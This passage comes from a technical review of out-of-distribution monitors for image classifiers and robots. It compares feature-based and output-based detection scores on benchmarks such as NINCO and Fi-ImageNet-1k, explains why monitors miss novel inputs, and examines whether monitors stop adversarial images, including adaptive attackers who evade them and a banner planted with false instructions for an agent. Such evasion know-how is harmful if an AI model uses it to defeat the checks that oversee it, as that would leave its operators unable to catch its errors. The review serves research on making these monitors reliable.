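These figures may understate how useful the alarms would be in practice. The full-spectrum test counts an alarm on a restyled picture of a dog as a mistake even if the classifier mislabels the dog. Mislabeling must be common among the added pictures, because the ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly but only 54.4% of the enlarged familiar set.

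### The same comparison on 44 models

A ranking from one ResNet-50 may not hold for other networks. Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet models, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%, on the same five unfamiliar sets. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the models.

| Score | All five sets | Near group | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7 | 65.6 | 58.9 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 64.0 | 58.6 |
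| Maximum logit | 49.0 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| GEN | 43.6 | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 62.7 | 54.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 58.8 | 49.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beats the MSP by ten points overall. Its lead is three points on the near group and about 15 on the far group. Nearest-neighbour scoring is worse than the MSP on the near group, as it was in OpenOOD.

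The choice of output score also matters. GEN, a newer score computed from the softmax probabilities, comes within about one point of the plain Mahalanobis distance on average and beats it on the near group.

Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distance, has a lower mean FPR95 than all four output scores in the table for 43 of the 44 models. The exception is a DeiT3-B vision transformer, on which GEN has a mean FPR95 of 46.0%, compared with 46.7% for Mahalanobis++. These results are the best evidence for feature scores on ordinary image benchmarks.

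Without the scaling, energy beats the plain distance in 12 of the 44 models. These include two SwinV2 transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and all three models that started from CLIP, a system trained to match images with text. On the SwinV2 models, energy accepts about 36% of unfamiliar images and the plain distance about 42%. With scaling, the distance beats energy in all five of these models.

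Scaling made the distance worse in three models. FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% in a ResNet-50, from 25.7% to 28.3% in a base-size vision transformer, and from 21.0% to 23.9% in a large one. The distance still beat every output score in the table for all three models.

Which score works best on a ResNet-50 depends on how the network was trained. In OpenOOD, the MSP easily beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy. On Müller and Hein's standard ResNet-50, which has 80.9% accuracy, the plain distance accepted 49.5% of unfamiliar images, the MSP 72.0% and energy 95.9%. The two papers report different metrics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the order of the MSP and the plain distance clearly reverses. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50 whose training had pulled images of the same class together in feature space. On that network, energy accepted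 47.3%, the plain distance 95.5% and Mahalanobis++ 44.5%. An engineer therefore has to test scores on the actual trained network rather than choose one by architecture.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Some of the apparent failures in older benchmarks are labelling errors. Many photographs labelled as unfamiliar contain an ImageNet object, so a detector that correctly accepts one is marked wrong. The NINCO dataset was built by hand to avoid this. As part of the same work, 400 images were drawn from each of 11 popular OOD datasets, and removing those that contained an ImageNet object left 2,715 of the 4,400.

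Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how this cleaning changes the scores of EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. Using the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, they found a mean FPR95 of 22.6% on the full datasets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On the Species dataset, FPR95 dropped from 40.2% to 15.1%.

NINCO is therefore a fairer test than most. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the scaling used in Mahalanobis++ improved the plain Mahalanobis distance by 10.9 points on NINCO, compared with 7.6 points over all five sets. The best result on NINCO was an FPR95 of 18.4%, from a large ConvNeXtV2 network.

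### Sparse latent features

Each number in a feature vector usually reflects several visual properties. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to separate them. This small network rewrites a vision transformer's 768 features as 7,680 numbers, sets all but the 128 largest to zero, and learns to reconstruct the original features from those 128.

They averaged these sparse vectors over the training images of each class. The resulting profile shows which of the 7,680 units normally respond to a plant pot, for example, and how strongly. To score a new image, the monitor does the following:

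1. It takes the class that the classifier predicts and finds the 15% of units with the highest averages in that class's profile.
2. It rescales the image's values on those units so that they sum to 1, giving P, and does the same with the profile, giving Q.
3. It computes the score Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two patterns match exactly.

Unfamiliar images mostly activated the same units as images of the class the classifier assigned them, but more weakly and more evenly. The rescaling removes the difference in overall strength, so the score depends only on how activation is distributed across the units.

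On a ViT-B/16 transformer, the sparse method had a mean FPR95 of 41.0% over OpenOOD's five sets, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, 44.4% for the plain distance and 63.8% for MSP. Almost all the gain over the relative distance came from the far group, since the two were within 0.2 points on the near group. The relative distance had a slightly higher AUROC, at 87.6% compared with 87.3%. On a Swin transformer, the sparse method did worse than both Mahalanobis distances, with an FPR95 of 44.0% compared with 42.7% and 41.4%.

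*Sparsity as a Key* doesn't compare its method with Mahalanobis++, the most important comparison. The sparse method improved on the plain distance by 3.5 points on its better network, less than half the average improvement Müller and Hein got from scaling alone. The sparse method's main advantage may be that an engineer could look up which expected units failed to respond. That would require knowing what each unit represents, which Oh and colleagues left for future work.

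### Stronger encoders

Barkley and colleagues tested whether the choice of score matters less with a better encoder. They used three sizes of DINOv3, a later version of the DINOv2 encoder in OpenVLA, without changing the weights. They tested two scores that don't need class labels. One is Mahalanobis distance. The other, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model trained on familiar features to estimate the slope and curvature of their density around a new feature vector.

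They tested the scores on small-image pairs and on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Score | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 91.9 | 96.9 |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.7 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
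| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.2 | 83.8 | 91.0 |

Several easier pairs, such as CIFAR10 photographs and celebrity faces, scored nearly 100% at every encoder size, so they are of little use for judging the effect of scaling. On one pair, with CIFAR10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly, from 99.7% with the small encoder to 98.3% with the large one.

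The harder ImageNet-200 pairs are more informative. Mahalanobis led with the small encoder (an average gap of 9.3 points), and ReSCOPED led with the base encoder (3.7 points). The two were practically tied with the large encoder (0.5 points), so the simpler formula was enough there.

Both are feature scores, so the experiment can't show whether output scores also catch up. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their small ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet-200's labels, had an average MSP AUROC of 83.3% on the same two unfamiliar sets. The label-free distance averaged 79.7% with the base DINOv3 encoder and 88.7% with the large one. Class-based Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-18's features reached only 61.9%. Upgrading the encoder can therefore matter more than switching between feature and output scores.

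### Unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet

Most unfamiliar test images come from a different collection than the familiar ones, so a detector could separate the two by resolution or photographic style without responding to the objects in them. Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced this problem by finding unfamiliar images among those mislabelled in ImageNet itself.

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that annotators agreed show something identifiable outside the 1,000 classes. They come from the 2,597 images that an earlier project left without a class when it relabelled all 50,000 in the validation set. Two annotators examined each of the 2,597 using a written description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and the most similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. One of the 655 images shows a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels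 "electric ray", and another shows a concert tuba labelled "French horn". People accepted these wrong labels when ImageNet was built, so the set is deliberately close to a worst case.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each of eight supervised models, meaning models with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives FPR95 in percent. "Scaled" means the feature vectors have equal length, as in Mahalanobis++.

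| Model | Best of the 21 scores | Its FPR95 | FPR95 of the best output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 80.2 | 84.6 |
| SwinV2-B | NAC, another feature score | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis++ | 69.0 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g | ViM | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 67.8 | 69.9 |
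| EVA02-L | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | Relative Mahalanobis, scaled | 64.4 | 70.8 |

A Mahalanobis-type score is best for six of the eight models, but it beats the best output score by only 1.6 to 6.4 points. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on a single FPR95 figure is up to ±3.9 points, so several of these leads could be due to chance. All of the scores also do badly. The best detector for EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of the unfamiliar images here, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. None of the 22 additional classifiers in an extended test did better than DINOv3-7B's 64.4%.

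The feature scores look better when measured by AUROC. For EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 83.8%, compared with 77.9% for GEN, the best output score by FPR95. Less than two points of this difference can come from thresholds that accept more than 95% of familiar images, because that range covers only a twentieth of the area that AUROC measures and both scores miss about two thirds of the unfamiliar images there. The rest comes from thresholds that reject more than 5% of familiar images, which would cause too many false alarms for most robots.

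The results also limit what anyone can conclude from the DINOv3 scaling study. DINOv3-7B is much larger than the encoders Barkley and colleagues used, but the choice of score still made a large difference. The plain class-based Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 93.0% of the unfamiliar images, energy accepted 70.8%, and the scaled relative distance accepted 64.4%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a lower figure in its abstract, where no combination of classifier and detector got an FPR95 below 51%. That figure comes from SigLIP2-g, which had no training on ImageNet's labels and classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of the 1,000 class names. With ordinary output scores, SigLIP2-g's best FPR95 was 71.8%.

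To improve on this, Rozumnyi and colleagues added "negative labels", names of things outside the 1,000 classes. If *a* measures how well an image matches a name, the score is

share = Σ_known *a* / (Σ_known *a* + Σ_negative *a*)

and a low share means that the image is probably unfamiliar. They had GPT-5.4 list 20 easily confused neighbours for every ImageNet class, about 19,600 names in total. This reduced SigLIP2-g's FPR95 to 51.3%, and adding 5,000 dictionary words brought it to 51.2%. So 64.4% is the best result for a supervised classifier, and 51% is the best for any practical method they tried.

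The lowest FPR95 on this test therefore came from an output score, though one with a much longer list of possible outputs. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used the correct names of the 655 images as negative labels, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. Nobody could do that in deployment, but the result shows that the model's features distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray. The general-purpose scores fail because they include no information about which differences matter.

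### What still images can't show about a moving agent

These benchmarks score unrelated photographs one at a time, so FPR95 doesn't measure whether a monitor's errors are independent across the many frames in which a robot usually sees an object. Suppose a monitor accepts an unfamiliar object in 65% of frames. If its errors were independent, it would miss the object in ten frames in a row only about 1.3% of the time. If the object resembles something familiar from every angle, the monitor might miss it in all ten frames 65% of the time. Similarly, a monitor that rejects 5% of familiar frames would raise at least one false alarm in ten frames about 40% of the time if its errors were independent, and less often if they came in clusters.

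Image benchmarks also don't measure whether an alarm comes in time. An alarm is useless after a gripper has crushed a cup, but scores on still images don't penalize the delay. A robot's actions also affect what its camera records next. A small error in reaching can move a wrist camera to a viewpoint that no demonstration included, which makes the features more unusual after the policy has already started to fail. A monitor could therefore separate successful and failed runs very well on such footage without giving any useful warning.

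Finally, Mahalanobis++ performed best on average in the 44-model comparison, but the version that Müller and Hein tested needs class labels, which many robot policies lack.

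## Why do feature monitors miss some novel inputs and flag harmless ones?

Better formulas and larger encoders reduce a feature monitor's mistakes, but some mistakes result from what the monitor measures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither feature scores nor output scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance from the training features and uncertainty about the label are only clues, so a monitor can compute either one correctly and still miss a novel input or flag a harmless one.

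Training a network only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what makes a dog different from both. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR10, it labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Output scores can also flag harmless inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. These photographs come from the same collection as the training images, but the classifier has low confidence in any one label because it could name several objects. Output scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

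Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Intuitively, this is because someone could assemble, for any score, a set of unfamiliar images that all score as normal.

What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the engineer's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine training images split evenly between dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, so each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density model that captures the breeds accurately will then rate every dog as more unusual than every cat. Those ratings are useless to an engineer who wants to detect other animals, and a cruder model that only distinguished dogs from cats would work better.

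### Information that is missing or badly weighted

A feature monitor can miss an unfamiliar image because the features don't contain the relevant difference, or because they contain it but the distance formula gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues separated these causes using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

To test whether the features were missing information, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. On the harder image sets, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images when tested on images it had not been trained on. Li and colleagues call the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible for any feature-based method.

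That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the familiar classes lie on either side of (0, 0). If every unfamiliar image had features at (0, 0), a linear oracle would do no better than guessing, but the distance to the nearest class mean would reach an AUROC of at least 0.86. In practice, the limit seems to be a fair guide. Li and colleagues compared six common scores on 12 models, and the best one consistently performed worse than the oracle.

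To test for bad weighting, they combined the familiar and unfamiliar features and kept only the directions in which these varied most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle, so most of these models' avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

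An engineer can't select the right directions in advance, because they depend on the unfamiliar images. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000, improved detection of those photographs. The same directions worsened detection of textures and of the plants and animals in iNaturalist. On the vision transformers, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only familiar images, were little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

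Bad weighting also explains some false alarms. A harmless change in lighting can produce a large Mahalanobis distance if it moves the features in a direction where they barely varied during training. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which removes this weighting. As they did, the fit to familiar features got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. This isn't a general remedy, because the low-variance directions were the most useful in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with house numbers.

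Training on examples of unfamiliar input helps only if they resemble what appears later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unfamiliar" class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be unsure about a large set of outlier images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by more than 10%.

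Classifiers trained with labels also outperform monitors on other kinds of data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how a transformer's features move when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings that included documents and newsgroup posts, a linear classifier trained with labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No monitor fitted only to familiar data matched it. With posts about Mac hardware as the unfamiliar class, the classifier reached 0.88 and the monitors only 0.51 to 0.60.

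An engineer who has some examples of unfamiliar input can use the same comparison to find out whether the detector or the encoder needs fixing. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, makes this comparison on five tasks. On two of them, a classifier trained on labelled examples beat the average detector by about 0.08 in AUROC, so a better detector could help. On the other three, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than chance, which suggests that the encoder had discarded the difference between familiar and unfamiliar input. The diagnosis applies only to the kinds of input in the engineer's examples.

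Some apparent misses come from errors in the benchmark. Balachandran found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, on a set of scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although both the classifier and the detector had been trained on memos. When Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A sign of this error is that a reader trained with labels separates the classes almost perfectly while every monitor does badly. Among 24 standard pairs of datasets, only CIFAR100 with CIFAR10 showed this pattern, and that pair is hard for reasons other than a benchmark error. This mistake therefore doesn't explain the poor results on standard benchmarks.

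### How training discards the difference

Li and colleagues show that an encoder's features can lack the information needed to detect a novel input. They trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached about 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training did not reward the network for learning how cats and dogs differ.

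Feature monitors can miss novel inputs because of feature collapse, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as a network placing unfamiliar inputs in the regions of feature space that familiar inputs occupy. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) attributes this to the network having no incentive to map new kinds of input differently. If two images have identical features, they also have identical logits, so switching to an output score doesn't help. To tell them apart, a monitor would need the raw image, an earlier layer or a different encoder.

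A milder version can occur in ordinary, accurate networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%. Above that level, it declined very slightly on average (a rank correlation of −0.08), so accuracy barely predicts how well a monitor will work. Some of the recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending training pictures together, compressed the features and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

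Krumpl and colleagues found that scores based on outputs or particular activation patterns declined more than scores based on the geometry of the features. But *CORE* (2026) reports that feature scores differ most between convolutional networks and transformers, while output scores are the most consistent. A feature monitor may therefore keep working under a new training recipe but still need a fresh evaluation when the engineer changes the architecture.

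One way to prevent collapse is to force the network to preserve distances:

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here *f* is the encoder, d_I is the distance between two images, d_F is the distance between their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound stops different images from getting the same features, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the image from causing a huge change in the features.

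*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses a constraint that keeps different inputs from collapsing to the same features, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains the usual way to impose it, spectral normalization. Many networks consist of residual layers, which output x + g(x), where x is the layer's input and g is a learned function. Spectral normalization rescales the weights inside g to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g(x₁) and g(x₂) never differ by more than *c* times the distance between x₁ and x₂, with *c* below 1, the layer's outputs stay at least (1 − *c*) times as far apart as its inputs.

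The weak point is the input distance, d_I. Spectral normalization preserves Euclidean distance, which for images measures differences between pixels. Brightening a photograph of a cat can change its pixels more than replacing the cat with a dog of the same colour in the same pose. The constraint preserves both differences but gives no extra weight to the change of animal, which is the one that matters.

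*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that such constraints reduce collapse and can improve detection on simple tasks such as CIFAR10. On more complex tasks, they had little effect on detection and made the network generalize worse to shifted images. The main alternative trains the network to reconstruct its input from the features, but some features irrelevant to the classification still collapsed completely.

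The worse generalization is expected. A car should recognize a pedestrian in sun and in fog, and it can do so partly because its network ignores much of the difference. Li and colleagues point out that designers deliberately build this insensitivity into networks. The more insensitive a network is to fog, the less information about fog its later features contain, so an engineer who wants to detect fog should also monitor the image or an early layer.

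### Detecting what is absent

Even without complete collapse, an encoder responds to a limited set of patterns. According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, as *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarizes it, current models recognize unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and much less by the presence of new ones. A network trained on vehicles might have units that respond to wheels, windows and headlights. A horse activates few of them, so the logits fall and the monitor raises an alarm, even if no unit responds to the horse's mane.

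The same paper offers some support. When the familiar images were handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noisy images, which share fewer features with digits. When the familiar images were from CIFAR10, unfamiliar pictures shrunk to fit were harder to detect than pictures cropped to the same size, because cropping breaks up whole objects. These results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, since almost any detector would do worse on images that resemble the familiar ones. The weak, even activations that Oh and colleagues saw in their sparse autoencoders are more direct evidence.

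If the hypothesis is right, certain mistakes are predictable:

- A monitor can miss an unfamiliar object beside a familiar one. If a horse stands next to a van, the van still activates the wheel and window units. Scoring each object or image patch separately would reduce this problem.
- A monitor can flag a familiar object that is partly hidden. A van behind a hedge loses its wheels and may look unfamiliar, although the driving system may handle it perfectly well.
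- A new object that shares most of its features with a known one can pass as that object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

The hypothesis applies most directly to logit scores, because a missing feature lowers the logit of the class that depends on it. A Mahalanobis distance also rises when a feature is unusually strong, so it can respond to unusual combinations of known patterns, but not to a pattern that the encoder doesn't represent. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) finds that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies of this kind. Its method also looks for parts of the input that the familiar features don't explain, which reduced the number of misses.

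Monitoring for missing features can be the right approach when the aim is to protect one output, such as the position estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. But an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway might leave intact all the features used for that estimate. The monitor would then accept the estimate, perhaps correctly, without warning about the vehicle.

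### When the target is the model's own errors

Most benchmarks score a detector on how well it recognizes unfamiliar images, although the stated purpose is usually to prevent mistakes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) instead tested how well detectors catch the classifier's errors. They measured the error rate among the predictions that a monitor accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. A monitor gets a lower, better score by rejecting wrong predictions before right ones.

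The table compares the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are average error rates in percent.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), familiar conditions | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| Known categories, unseen subtypes (BREEDS) | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Medical images with a shift (CAMELYON) | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR100 images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
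| Wildlife photographs, new species | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR100 with new objects from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers with unseen digits | 14.7 | 12.4 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) did better than the Mahalanobis distance on all six familiar test sets and all six covariate shifts in the full comparison. The Mahalanobis distance did better on most of the tests with new classes, but not on the wildlife test. Much of the change an outdoor camera encounters is covariate shift, so an engineer who ranks monitors only on tests with new objects can choose the wrong one.

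The earlier two-dimensional example suggests why the MSP does better on known classes. The MSP flags the point midway between two classes, where errors are likely, while the Mahalanobis distance flags the point whose unusual feature does not affect the decision.

Jaeger and colleagues tested the plain Mahalanobis distance, not the later Mahalanobis++, which might have done better. They also corrected a rounding problem that often affects the MSP. When a classifier is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round several different probabilities to exactly 1, so the monitor can no longer rank them. On CIFAR10, the transformer's AUROC for detecting its own errors was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit and 69.3% with 16-bit. Engineers who run networks at low precision to save time or power could easily underestimate output scores. Rescaling the logits before the softmax also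 reduces the problem.

Guérin and colleagues also found that a monitor's performance depends on what it is meant to detect. They compared six monitors in 54 scenarios, which included new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, flags an image when its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. It caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but showed no clear advantage at detecting unfamiliar images. Feature monitors can therefore be good at catching errors, though a high catch rate can come with many false alarms.

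They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to build the monitor's summary of normal features without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. Their ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that greatly enlarged the boxes. Across the 54 scenarios, removing such images from a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

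More recent work has kept the distinction. Dario and colleagues define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This definition suits robots better than a strict right-or-wrong test because a position estimate is never exactly correct and the tolerable error depends on the task. Krumpl and colleagues separately measure how well a score detects misclassified familiar images and how well it distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones, both correctly and incorrectly classified. A score that only reflects classification difficulty may look like a good novelty detector until unfamiliar images are compared with misclassified familiar ones.

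### How much broad pretraining helps

An encoder trained on only three classes, like the one in the cat and dog experiment, is unlikely to be deployed. DINOv2 and similar encoders learn from large, varied image collections without class labels, so their features should preserve many distinctions that a narrow classifier would discard. Li and colleagues agree that this broader training helps. With ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar set, the MSP's FPR95 was 77.4% for a ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. The DINOv3 scaling study found similar gains for feature scores on its harder tests.

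Broad pretraining therefore works well against feature collapse but does not fully solve it. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% with the largest DINOv2 model, and it fell very slowly with scale across the 12 models. That much missing information might be tolerable for many robots.

Using a larger encoder helps less with the weighting problem, which is deciding how much each feature difference should count. The largest models still had a wide gap between the best practical score and the oracle, and choosing the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap. A richer encoder represents more differences, both relevant and irrelevant, but does not give the monitor a way to separate them.

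Pretraining can also make a test easier by making its "unfamiliar" objects familiar to the encoder. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped suddenly for those pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which contains the categories in ImageNet-OOD. Their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet classes hardly changed. This pretraining helps a robot that meets a common object missing from its own training data, since the encoder may already represent that object well. But the higher AUROC is much weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an object, sensor fault or type of damage that was also missing from the pretraining data.

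The advantage may shrink if engineers train the encoder further on a narrow robot task, because that training again rewards only the distinctions the task needs. They could keep a frozen copy of the original encoder for the monitor. The copy would preserve more distinctions, but the robot would no longer act on its features, so the monitor could miss a fault that exists only in the retrained encoder.

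Broad pretraining helps least with the mismatch between novelty and error. The transformer in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison was pretrained on ImageNet, and the MSP still predicted its errors better except on new classes. A better encoder can reduce errors, but a novelty detector isn't designed to flag the ones that remain on familiar images, such as when a robot fails in a scene that looks normal.

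## Can feature monitors detect adversarial images?

Feature monitors detect many adversarial images that were not designed to evade them, but there is only weak evidence that they stop attackers who know about the monitor.

A novel image reaches a robot by chance, so a monitor that catches 95% of novel images in a representative test should catch about 95% of similar ones in use. An attacker, however, chooses images that cause errors, and may choose one of the 5% that the monitor misses. Researchers therefore distinguish fixed attackers, who target the model and ignore the monitor, from adaptive attackers, who also try to evade the monitor. Detectors that do well against fixed attackers have often failed against adaptive ones.

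Adversarial images also come in three forms that need separate evidence:

- A small perturbation changes many pixels by amounts that people hardly notice. Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, written 8/255.
- A patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the scene.
- A misdirecting image contains something meant to change what an agent does, such as a web banner with false instructions. The encoder may represent the banner perfectly well.

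### An unusual route to the wrong class

Suppose a small perturbation makes a classifier label a cat as a truck. The image still looks like a cat, but the last layer's features have to look more like a truck's. The network may therefore produce a combination of early and late features that neither cats nor trucks normally cause. The logits are computed from only the last layer's features, so a monitor that reads several layers might detect an attack that an output score misses.

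In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested their multi-layer Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images. They trained its layer weights on normal and adversarial images from a tenth of the test set and evaluated it on the rest. The table gives AUROC in percent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, under four standard attack methods, of which FGSM is the simplest. The comparison detector combines feature density with the MSP.

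| Attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM only | Density and MSP, trained on this attack | Density and MSP, trained on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 82.3 | 16.2 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 | 76.8 |
| CW | 95.8 | 93.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 |

These results were strong for the time, and the detector mostly kept working on attacks that were missing from its training. But all four attackers were fixed, so success on an unseen attack shows only that the detector generalizes from one fixed attacker to another. It is little evidence that the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it. The experiment also didn't compare the detector with a baseline score computed from outputs alone.

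### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to check, without attacking the detector, whether a detection claim is plausible. Tramèr treats the classifier and its monitor as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

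From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. For each incoming image, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the original system and uses the label if there is one.
2. If the system rejects the image, it searches all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for any that the system accepts, and uses that image's label.

If an attacker moves an image by at most ε/2, every image within ε/2 of the altered one is within ε of the original. The system is robust at that distance, so any label it gives these images is correct. The search always finds a label, because the original image is among them and the system accepts it. The new classifier is therefore robust on at least as large a share of images as the system is.

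The search would take far too long to run in practice. The result still matters because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. For example, a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best real classifier of the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%, so anyone who would doubt a claim of 90% for the classifier should equally doubt it for the detector.

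Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Lee and colleagues' results implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. This calculation treats a detector's results on fixed attacks as if they held for all attacks. Most of the 14 papers had not tested adaptive attackers, and later evaluations broke many of the detectors completely. The 2018 AUROC figures are still valid for the four attack methods tested, but they are not evidence of security.

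Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy against image changes of up to 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject images roughly doubled the size of change the system could handle, as the theory predicts, but gave no further benefit.

The theorem applies however the system rejects images, whether by a Mahalanobis distance, the MSP, a combination of the two or a second encoder, so moving the monitor from the output to the features does not avoid the problem. The same proof works for a robot's response to a single image, with "acceptable action" in place of "correct label". The theorem shows that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance, not that it is impossible.

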